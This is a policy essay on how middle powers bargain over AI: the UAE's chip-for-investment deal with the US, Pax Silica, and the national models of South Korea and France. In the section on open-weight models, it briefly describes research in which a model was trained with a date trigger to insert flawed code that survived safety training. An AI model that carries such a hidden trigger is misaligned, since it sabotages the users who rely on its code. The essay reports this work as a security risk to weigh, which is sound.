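Britain has a little leverage over American AI companies because it tests their models well. The United Arab Emirates has tried to gain more leverage by offering money, electricity and land. Starting in 2023, its main AI company, G42, gave up Chinese suppliers in return for American chips, and in 2025 the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres near Abu Dhabi. By late 2026 only the first 200 megawatts had taken shape, and Iran had attacked other American data centres in the country.

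### How G42 gave up its Chinese partners

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42. The company used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, TikTok's owner. American officials feared that anything they let G42 buy would end up in China, and in 2023 the US government began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to the Emirates. That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024, G42's investment arm had sold its Chinese shares. The Emirati state did not go as far, since the country's mobile networks had also bought from Huawei.

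Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement developed with both governments. G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment and follow rules on security and on who could use the technology. If it broke these promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. This left Microsoft to enforce American policy on a company it part-owned. Its stake gave it a reason to be lenient, but it also needed export licences for its own data centres in the Emirates, which encouraged it to be strict.

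Those licences came slowly. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, under President Joe Biden, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 in September. Together they are equivalent to roughly 26,000 H100s. Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026) puts Microsoft's total commitment to the country since 2023 at $15.2 billion, including more than $7.9 billion to be spent between 2026 and 2029.

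### The campus and who may use it

President Trump announced the campus on a visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Reuters reported at the time that a draft agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies with data centres in the country. The US government said American companies would run the data centres and sell cloud services from them across the region.

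In return, the White House said, the UAE would bring its security rules closer to American ones and stop chips from being diverted. It would also pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was already a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) quotes the minister's figure as the cost of the full 5-gigawatt campus. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone, which is more plausible because the chips for a gigawatt already cost tens of billions of dollars.

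The Commerce Department has approved far fewer chips than the draft would have allowed. In November 2025 it authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they would use about 70 megawatts, which is about a third of the campus's first 200 megawatts and less than 2 per cent of the full plan. At the draft's rate, the Emirates could have filled a gigawatt of capacity every year.

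The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says the campus could serve roughly half the world's population. The US government has some say over whom it serves, because its November rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies also applies to the campus.

### What had arrived by late 2026

Al Otaiba said in May that the first chips had arrived and that the first 200 megawatts would start up "very soon" (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). In June, officials promised 500 megawatts before the end of the year (Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026)). But in August an executive at Khazna, the G42 company building the campus, still spoke of 200 megawatts. He said workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment inside, and that Khazna would hand over capacity to customers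 this year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). Khazna wants to sell that capacity, so its account may be optimistic.

*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 27 October 2026) said it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed and that everything after it was still only planned. A month later the same newspaper wrote that the campus "will house" Stargate UAE. So about eighteen months after the announcement, the Emirates had some chips and two buildings, representing 4 per cent of the planned power capacity. That is fast for construction on this scale, but it is a small part of what the bargain promised.

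The Emirates has also received software. On 2 November its state oil company, ADNOC, announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI. According to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026), ADNOC will use OpenAI's models to connect its drilling plans, reservoir studies, shipping and sales, and hopes to cut planning time from months to a few hours. Specialists will still make the important decisions.

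### The Iranian strikes

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the Emirates and hit another Amazon site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power in the Emirates. Gupta calls the attacks the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In April the Iranian military released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that data centres across the region could be hit if the war resumed.

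Iran was attacking Gulf states that hosted American forces, so the Emirates would have been in danger even without the data centres, but the data centres gave Iran more targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that such buildings may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Here the rival was the United States but the buildings were in the Emirates, which makes this entrapment in Snyder's sense. The location makes it worse. NDTV Profit reports that the campus is being built near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

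*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Emirates is now changing the design, citing six people familiar with the plans who spoke to Reuters. A network of smaller sites around the country would probably replace the single site of ten square miles. Officials are considering interceptors against drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and halls underground or inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is going ahead as planned while it keeps reviewing the details.

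Spreading the campus across several sites makes it harder to destroy but less useful. Each site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup generators, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together. A scattered network would be better suited to answering users' questions than to training a leading model.

### What each side can withhold

The United States can refuse the next licence or stop an American company from providing its models. It did the latter in June, when the Emirates lost access to Fable 5 along with countries that had promised Washington nothing. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, then asked for "trusted partners and strategic partners" to have a part in the process, so that they would not have controls imposed on them (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*). The Emirates lost access and is asking to be consulted next time, so it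 does not yet have much leverage over the United States.

The Emirates' money gives it less leverage than the totals might lead one to expect. Al Otaiba said his country had already invested a trillion dollars in the United States and committed $1.4 trillion over the next decade. The money already spent gives the Emirates little leverage. The new commitment comes to about $140 billion a year across AI, energy and manufacturing, at most a fifth of what the five big American technology companies expected to invest in 2026. American AI companies would notice if Emirati money stopped, but most of them could carry on.

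Electricity gives the Emirates a better bargaining advantage. The National reports that projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and that new AI campuses can wait years. In the Emirates, state companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. One project, due in 2027, combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with enough batteries to deliver 1 gigawatt day and night. But the full campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now, so the Emirates has to build most of the power supply before it can offer it.

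An American president can also reduce the UAE's bargaining power. On 20 November Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026), which argues that this could help Gulf companies that compete with American ones. That may be true of firms that make cooling equipment, but nobody in the Gulf makes a substitute for Nvidia's chips.

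### Whether a data centre on your soil is leverage

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the activities that take place in a country from those that its own companies run elsewhere. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam has four activities on its territory, while its own companies hold one position. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of connection gives a government control by itself. Under the 2025 draft, the Emirates would have hosted all the chips but owned only a fifth of them.

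The Emirati government could still cut off electricity to the other four-fifths or seize the buildings. The owners would probably erase their models remotely and Nvidia would stop its support, but the chips would still work for a while, and the Emirates could run open-weight models on them. The country would then never get another shipment. The threat is therefore believable only if relations have already collapsed, when it is least useful for getting better terms.

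A host's leverage also changes with time. It is greatest just after a delivery of chips and then declines, so the host should settle the terms of the next delivery early. Suppose a cluster costs $40 billion, of which $10 billion pays for buildings and power and $30 billion for chips. If Washington stops the export licences before the chips arrive, Emirati investors are left with $10 billion of buildings that have few other uses, while the American companies install the chips in Texas. Once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, the companies have $30 billion at risk there, and both sides would lose from a quarrel. But if chips lose a fifth of their original value each year, the companies' stake falls to $12 billion after three years, and the host needs new licences to replace them.

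The chips that G42 owns and operates itself give it more protection, since it can keep running its own models on them if relations worsen. Cabral mentions two Emirati models, Jais and K2 Think. The first version of K2 Think was based on Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so G42's break with Chinese suppliers did not end the country's use of Chinese AI. The Emirati government seems to be hedging a little, which is sensible. It also has good reason to deny this while the Commerce Department decides on licences, as Al Otaiba did in May when he said, "We are not hedging."

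The Chatham House paper describes the Emirates as aligning "from a position of strength" and calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". This fairly describes the bargaining in 2025, when the Emirates used its capital and energy while it still had a choice of partners and got an offer of chips that few other countries could have got. But the paper came out before the June order, and the deal may leave the Emirates poorly protected if the United States stops deliveries. The paper advises putting terms in writing, yet the public summaries of the campus agreement list what the Emirates must invest and protect and mention no notice period for a halt in deliveries.

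### Pax Silica and what its members get

Washington has since offered a looser version of this bargain to many more countries. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and the Emirates joined in January. Members sign a statement of intent, rather than a treaty, to cooperate on minerals, chips, energy and data centres, to rely less on suppliers that might coerce them, and to protect sensitive technology from rival states. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht writes that allies can take part in American software and AI infrastructure in exchange for giving the United States access to their chip-making, minerals and advanced factories.

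Leicht likes the principle because he thinks shared values no longer hold alliances together when governments change, and that an ally is safer if it makes something the United States needs. He also sees two risks. First, the United States is trying to build the same industries at home that it wants from its allies, so a member may be useful only until the American factories open. Second, Washington ties technology to other disputes. In the week he was writing, it had reportedly halted a technology deal with Britain to get trade concessions.

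The EU and several European governments signed the Pax Silica declaration in late June 2026, when the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force or only just ending. Axios noted that it was odd for the White House to sign up partners while keeping the best American models from them. The order had also applied to earlier signatories, such as Japan. The Europeans still had some reason to join, because Pax Silica may help them withstand Chinese pressure over minerals and the declaration asked little of them. A Commission spokesman said a week later that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation".

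The conditions for access may be getting stricter. The draft State Department letter of August would bar members from joining competing schemes, and in November nine partners, including the Emirates, pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology. A member that accepts each new condition without getting a licence or guarantee in return gives something up for a promise the US government can still withdraw.

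### Whether Europe should make a similar offer

Some Europeans want to copy the Emirati bargain. *Europe 2031*, a scenario that appeared in 2026, imagines the continent economically ruined by losing access to frontier models. Its critics say it proposes giving American cloud companies energy and building permits in exchange for guaranteed access. Leicht's essay *Alliance Engine* goes further. Cristina Caffarra (2026) quotes and attacks it in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. Caffarra is a competition economist and a leader of EuroStack, a campaign for European technology suppliers, so she has a stake in the debate, and she suspects her opponents of having one too.

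Leicht accepts that hosting data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy". He reportedly wants European manufacturers to form joint ventures with American labs. The labs would bring models, and the manufacturers would bring machinery, expertise and decades of data on how their factories work. Governments would subsidise the ventures and relax the rules on industrial data. The two sides' assets would become so intertwined that neither could take the profits and leave, and allies would "gain leverage over America's AI industry".

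Caffarra replies that profits go to whoever has the better outside option. A factory that has run on one company's model for years cannot easily switch, while the lab has other customers. She thinks Europe has already made this mistake with online platforms. European businesses built apps and shops on American services and expected fair terms because an app store needs apps, but with two app stores and two million apps, each business had little bargaining power.

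That comparison is her best argument. If a lab serves 1,000 similar factories and one leaves, the lab loses a thousandth of its sales, but the factory loses its whole system. The leverage Leicht describes could exist for Europe as a whole and still be useless to each company in it, unless the companies or their governments bargain together. A firm like ASML, which has no competitor, would have much more leverage than a maker of ordinary pumps.

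Much of the rest of the dispute depends on facts:

- **How much better frontier models are in a factory.** Leicht, as Caffarra quotes him, finds small specialised models worse on both cost and quality. In Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, she answers that open-weight models have narrowed the gap and that European companies already use them. Few factories would notice a lag of three months, though models small enough for a factory's own server are further behind.
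- **Whether American companies need Europe, and for how long.** The queue for the American grid supports Leicht. Trump's threat to tax foreign data centres, and the push to bring manufacturing home, support Caffarra.
- **Whether a manufacturer's data can stay where it is.** Caffarra doubts it, because a model that runs a business would see its designs, prices and customer contracts. The Pentagon runs Claude on systems that Anthropic cannot see into, so it is technically possible. A mid-sized German toolmaker may not be able to get the same terms.
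- **Whether Europe could build its own data centres.** EuroStack says that Europe has the money and technology and lacks only customers, since the American cloud companies already have them. If so, large orders from European governments would help more than a deal with Washington.

They also disagree about contracts. Caffarra writes that in the long term these are "almost never enforceable", which goes too far, because companies regularly enforce long contracts in court. EuroStack makes the point better when it doubts that any promise would survive an executive order. Leicht came close to agreeing in *The Moonshot*, written in June just after the Fable 5 shutdown, where he conceded that "no interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds" the current administration. He still called mutual dependence the best hope, but argued that a country that wants real sovereignty would have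 to build a frontier model itself.

ADNOC's deal with OpenAI may provide the first good evidence of how these deals turn out. It is close to what Leicht recommends, with an American model used across the records of a large industrial company. But ADNOC also has its own 70-billion-parameter model, ENERGYai, which draws on more than 50 years of company data. If ADNOC keeps ENERGYai good enough to replace OpenAI's model, it can refuse a price rise in 2029. If it lets ENERGYai fall behind because OpenAI's model is better, Caffarra will have been right about these deals. A European manufacturer that signs a similar deal could test whether it can still switch by running one plant on a different model for a month each year and measuring what it loses.

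## National models in South Korea and France

ADNOC can turn to its own model if OpenAI's terms get worse. South Korea and France want the same protection for a whole country. The South Korean government subsidises companies that compete to build a national model, while France relies mostly on one private company, Mistral. Both countries now have good models that anyone can download, but neither has a frontier model, and both depend on Nvidia's chips.

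### South Korea's knockout competition

South Korea's science ministry launched its competition in June 2025 to develop models that Korean organisations could train, change and run without a foreign lab, with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, describe how the competition works. Fifteen groups of companies applied, and the ministry chose five: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. Roughly every six months it would drop the weakest and give its share of the support to the others, until two were left. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user trials for 25.

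For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. The total budget is about $350 million, or 0.05% of what the five big American technology companies expected to invest in 2026.

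In January 2026 NC AI came last and left the competition. The ministry also disqualified Naver, once a favourite, because its model processed images and sound with components from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. Teams could copy foreign designs but had to train every part themselves. Kan and colleagues say the ministry settled this rule only after the teams had submitted their models. In The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*, the ministry gives a harsher account, describing Naver's whole entry as a fine-tuned foreign model.

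The ministry then invited new applicants for the empty place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao declined. An industry insider said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) that many companies saw little to gain compared with the risk. The place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees.

Motif's model did best on public benchmarks in the next round, but the ministry eliminated it on 18 August. Motif complained that the scoring formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the main index to about four points (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). According to Kan and colleagues, Motif came last with both the experts and the users. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts the gap between first and last place at 2.4 points in the expert reviews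 and 5 in the user trials, together more than enough to cancel a four-point lead.

The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that Motif's model was less usable and less widely applicable than the others. That objection is fair if the government wants a model Korean factories can use next year. But the users knew whose model they were trying, so they may have favoured familiar names. The experts also graded criteria such as "ecosystem impact", on which a conglomerate has a large advantage over a team of 30.

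### How the Korean models compare

The main index, from Artificial Analysis, combines nine tests into one score. Claude Opus 5 ranked first in early August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The other foreign scores below are from July and use a slightly older version of the index, which gives most models nearly the same score as the August version.

| Model | Country | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 63 |
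| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 59 (July) |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | China | 57 (July) |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 51 (July) |
| Motif 3 (open-weight) | South Korea | 47 |
| Upstage's Solar Open 2 | South Korea | 37 |
| SK Telecom's A.X K2 | South Korea | 35 |
| LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea | 31 |

A Korean model would have needed about 60 points to reach 95 per cent of the leader's score. Motif 3 reached 75 per cent, and LG's model reached 49 per cent. Still, Kim (2026), in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*, reports that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and fourth among open-weight models. It also beat the best American open-weight models of the time.

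Motif did this with 768 Nvidia B200 chips. Kan and colleagues put the total computing cost, including experiments, at about $15 million and conclude that any major country could afford a decent model of its own. That is true today but may not remain so. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows 2 to 3.5 times a year. If the cost of a model as far behind the leaders as Motif's grows at the same rate, it will reach between $240 million and $2.3 billion in four years.

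### Seoul's second, larger project

In August, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned his own competition, asking whether rules designed a year and a half earlier could still be valid when AI changes every three to six months. In early October, the ministry announced a separate "frontier" project for 2027. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the government would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in exchange for shares, and participating companies would have to match it. The plan sets aside 3.9 trillion won to provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, so more than four-fifths of the public money depends on one American supplier.

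Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training skilled people, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science Ministry sets 2027 budget at $22.5B with focus on AI transformation*. Most of the project's money will probably come from this 4.6 trillion won.

The name "frontier" overstates the project. Nam describes its aim as competing with the leading Chinese open-weight models. Even with the companies' contributions, its funding would be about 1 per cent of what the five American companies spend in a single year.

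The original competition continues with LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee (2026) expects the ministry to choose two finalists in February. Each should get 1,000 chips for 2027 and can either join the frontier project or adapt its model for particular industries. In *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), Bae defends having both tracks because many factories need a model that suits their budget and security rules more than they need a huge one. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that this will work, since companies and ministries would use the frontier model if it succeeded. The opposition-minded lawmaker Han Dong-hoon says "What was lacking was our strategy," objecting that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the government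 set its 95 per cent target.

Han is right about the target, but the competition was a cheap way to find out what Korean companies could do before the government spent ten times as much. The government's worst mistake may have been dropping Motif, which Kan and colleagues think might now have to leave the country to find money and chips. Jie (2026) reports in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* that the frontier funding will be open to companies other than the finalists, so the government has a chance to correct this.

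### Mistral's money, owners and suppliers

Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 with two former Meta researchers. On 8 September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. Mistral expects annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion this year, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*.

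The French state is also a customer of Mistral. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the forces and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission use Mistral's models on infrastructure in France. In 2025 Mistral also agreed to develop military AI with Helsing, a German defence company.

Much of Mistral's money comes from abroad. Samsung led the September funding round. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) notes that the Dutch company ASML paid €1.3 billion for an 11 per cent stake in 2025. The American shareholders include Nvidia, Salesforce and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and funds managed by BlackRock joined this year. These investors may influence what Mistral sells, but they can't withdraw a model that is already running in a French ministry. A foreign takeover would be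 a bigger danger, but French law lets the government block one in AI. British ministers lacked that power when Google bought DeepMind.

Mistral's chips are harder to secure. It has borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris that will use Nvidia's chips and has committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden. Mensch wants the company to eventually rely entirely on its own data centres. That would protect it from cloud providers raising prices or prioritising other customers, but it would still need Nvidia's chips and an American export policy that allows their sale.

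### How far Mistral is behind

Mistral launched a preview of its best model, Large 4, on 6 October. Training it took about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). At an assumed rent of $5 an hour per chip, the training would cost about $29 million.

Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that Large 4 scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, the best result from outside the United States and China. The index had become harder since August, lowering Kimi K3's score from 57 to 44, so Large 4's score does not show that it is worse than Motif 3. Five Chinese open-weight models did better than Large 4, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 46. Large 4 cost $1.13 per task at its list price, almost nine times as much as MiMo. A French company that chooses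 Large 4 for general work is therefore paying extra for a European supplier.

Later that month Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an even harder index. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. GLM-5.3, one of the two best models whose weights people could already download, scored 32. GLM-5.3 had beaten Large 4 by seven points on the old index, so Large 4 was probably at least 26 points behind the leader. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

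Large 4 did best on a cybersecurity test, scoring 82 per cent, which Mistral claimed was the highest result of any model. GPT-6 Astra scored 0 on the same test and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1, largely because they declined tasks. On another of Mistral's security tests, Astra scored 37 per cent and Large 4 scored 16, so the 82 per cent score does not show that Mistral has the most skilled model. But the results do suggest a practical advantage of independence, since a French security team can use Large 4 to test its own network with attacks that an American company's safeguards would block.

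The same freedom helps criminals, who can download the model too. Large 4 probably adds little to what they already had, since MiMo scored 79 per cent on the same test. But if every middle power releases a strong model to be independent, nobody will be able to withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

### What a national model secures

Secret government work is the most obvious use for a national model, but a weak reason to train one. A ministry can run a national model on its own servers, but it can do the same with any open-weight model, including a free Chinese one.

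Mensch gives a stronger reason. According to Mint, he says customers want to be sure of getting a better model next year, and Mistral can promise that only if it keeps training its own. A country that only downloads models depends on foreign developers to keep releasing them.

Training models also gives a country people who understand how models work. They can adapt foreign models and check a supplier's claims about them, and they would be very hard to hire quickly after a supplier cut off access. Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reports that Artificial Analysis ranked South Korea a clear third in AI and credited its skilled people, public investment and the competition itself.

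Language is a less convincing reason to build a national model than governments often suggest. SK Telecom's model is very good at Korean, but a foreign company can also train on Korean text, and has a reason to if it wants Korean customers. A government could get much of the benefit by paying for good Korean data and tests.

Building a national model does not secure a country's supply of chips. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes a Stanford HAI study, published in July, which found that the "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often repackage reliance on American technology instead of reducing it. A country that buys these products gains more control over where its data are stored and whose law applies, but not over the chips and software the products run on.

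The finding also applies to South Korea and Mistral, though they are less exposed than a government that rents an OpenAI model in a local data centre. Washington could have that model switched off in an evening. If it stopped Nvidia's shipments instead, the chips already in Seoul or Paris would keep working for years, much as Britain's Trident missiles would. Korean and French developers would fall further behind with each new generation of chips, but they would have time to look for alternatives.

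Nvidia has good reason to keep selling to buyers in South Korea and France, though it cannot promise them an export licence. Kan and colleagues explain that a few giant companies buy a growing share of its chips and that most of these companies are designing their own, so Nvidia wants more customers.

South Korea also has leverage that France lacks, because the Korean company SK Hynix is one of Nvidia's most important suppliers of memory chips. Kan and colleagues believe, but have not confirmed, that Nvidia has used its closer ties with SK to get favourable memory prices and large deliveries for 2027. If so, South Korea may be trading some of its leverage for access to chips.

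### Carnegie's four scenarios

Whether a national model is worth building depends partly on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, divides the possibilities by how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier gap is.

Fast progress and a large gap lead to "Chokepoint World", in which one company or a small group has systems that others can't easily copy, and the American government has the motive and the means to ration them. A middle power's best strategy may be to control something the United States needs, such as part of the supply chain, so that Washington hesitates to cut off its access to AI. A national model would be too far behind to help much.

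Of the other three scenarios, "Tiered Access" combines slow progress with a large gap, so allies have time to negotiate for a place in the top tier. "Transform or Die" combines fast progress with a small gap. Everybody can get powerful AI, and the countries that reorganise their companies and ministries soonest do best. In "Adopt for Advantage", progress is slow and the gap is small, so a country can buy whatever is cheapest and concentrate on using it well. According to the Carnegie paper, leverage in the supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the ones most dangerous for middle powers.

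Progress in late 2026 is clearly fast, but the size of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models is harder to judge. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a summary of Sebastian Raschka's comparison, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after a proprietary model of equal ability. Llama 3.1, the best-known open-weight model of 2024, was 71 days behind. Open-weight developers have therefore roughly kept pace, but models may now improve more in 64 days than they did in 71 days in 2024.

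The choice of test matters even more. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12 because the new tests were harder. Kimi had the highest score of any model on one set of programming tasks, at 67 per cent, but on scientific research tasks it scored 34 per cent, compared with 63 for GPT-6 Astra.

Late 2026 is therefore closest to an early Chokepoint World. The gap is large in research, and the US government has already restricted the best models in cyber defence. Ordinary programming and office work, which most people in a middle power do, look more like Transform or Die. If open-weight models catch up on the harder tests in 2027, Transform or Die will fit better overall.

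### What a fallback is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country gains $100 billion a year from frontier AI and has a 10 per cent chance each year of being cut off. If its fallback keeps 70 per cent of that value during a cut-off, the expected saving per year is $100 billion × 0.7 × 0.1, or $7 billion, multiplied by the length of the cut-off in years. The fallback pays for itself if it costs less than that per year.

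| Length of cut-off | Loss with no fallback | Loss the fallback prevents | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | $4.9 billion | $3.5 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Six months | $50 billion | $35 billion | $3.5 billion |
| One year | $100 billion | $70 billion | $7 billion |

If cut-offs last only 18 days, as the one in June did, such a country could justify spending about as much each year as South Korea's first competition cost in total. It could justify spending $3.5 billion every year, the cost of the frontier project, only if it expected cut-offs of about six months.

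The calculation assumes the fallback is ready. A country that has always used American models through the internet may have few chips of its own, and a model that takes weeks to install would be unavailable for most of an 18-day cut-off. The country has to pay for enough servers to run its most important services, and its staff need to practise switching to the fallback.

The calculation also omits what may be the largest benefit, a better outside option in every negotiation. Suppose the country and its supplier split the country's gains from their deal equally. With no fallback, the deal is worth $100 billion a year to the country, and it gives up $50 billion. With a fallback worth $70 billion, the deal adds only $30 billion, and the country gives up $15 billion. The fallback therefore leaves the country $35 billion a year better off, even if nobody ever cuts off its access.

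No American lab could charge $50 billion, because the labs compete with one another. That figure is a more realistic estimate of what the American government might demand, since it can restrict all the labs at once and may want a trade concession or a vote. A fallback also makes a cut-off less likely, because threatening one is less useful if the cut-off would do the country less harm. But the other side has to believe that the country would switch, and it will doubt this if nobody has used the fallback for serious work.

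### Open-weight models as insurance

The cheapest fallback is a model someone else has trained. If a downloaded Chinese model keeps 70 per cent of the value and the national model keeps 65, the national model adds nothing to the table above as long as the country can use the Chinese one. If there is a one-in-five chance that it can't, the national model saves 0.1 × 0.2 × $65 billion, or $1.3 billion a year, assuming cut-offs last a year. That is still a lot of money, but it is less than a fifth of the $7 billion the model would save if the country had no other fallback.

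It therefore matters how likely the Chinese models are to fail. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever Beijing does, but there may never be a newer version to download. Kan and colleagues imagine a company in 2028 that has to keep its data in-house and is stuck with a 2027 model.

Licences are another problem. A business that earns more than $20 million a year from serving models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, before it can offer the model. A national cloud company might therefore need Moonshot's permission to supply Kimi to a whole country in an emergency, unless its government was willing to ignore the licence.

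A government also has to consider whether the model is safe. Running it on an isolated network stops it from sending data abroad, but its developer could have trained it to misbehave in particular circumstances. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a leading Chinese model has such a hidden fault. A library could reasonably take the risk, but an army probably should not.

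American open-weight models avoid some of these worries, but the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leaders. Mistral's Large 4 is worse than several Chinese models and costs more to run. For a NATO member, the best argument for Mistral is that a defence ministry can use the model without trusting either Beijing or a supplier that Washington can order to stop.

### Leicht's middle course

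In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues for modest national models and several deals to import the best foreign ones. He thinks no middle power can reach the frontier, because the leaders are expanding their data centres faster than anyone else plans to. But he thinks it is reckless to assume that good AI will always be for sale.

Leicht describes three dangers. A supplier might keep raising its prices, as some software companies do. The remedy is to build systems in which one model can replace another. Suppliers might also ration computing power when it is scarce, as oil producers do with oil, so a country should buy from data centres in several places and own some itself. Finally, a supplier might cut the country off altogether. Leicht believes that nobody can afford full protection against this, but a government can run its security services on its own secure machines, and allies can share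 a fallback such as Mistral.

The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June support his caution about cut-offs. Import deals with three American companies protect well against the first danger and somewhat against the second, but the US government can override all three at once.

The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration at about the time the June order ended, although Leicht had also expected an outright cut-off to destroy the exporting country's credibility for a long time. A short cut-off seems to harm the United States less than he assumed, which makes another one more likely and the fallback more valuable.

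Mistral's finances show that, at least for now, a company behind the frontier can survive. He was unsure of this, since such a company's costs would rise with the leaders' while most of the revenue went to them. Mistral has found customers who will pay for control, and the US government's behaviour has helped it find more. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

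Leicht's strongest warning is political. He argues that a government that has paid for a national model will be tempted to make people use it and will find it hard to admit that the model is falling behind. He complains that French civil servants already have to use a poor domestic substitute for Zoom. South Korea admitted within 18 months that its first plan was not enough, sooner than he feared, but it responded with a project ten times as large. The real test will come in 2027, when its ministries have to choose between the finalists' models and better foreign ones. If they use the Korean models for secret files and as a backup they have practised using, and buy the best available models for everything else, South Korea will be doing roughly what Leicht recommends.

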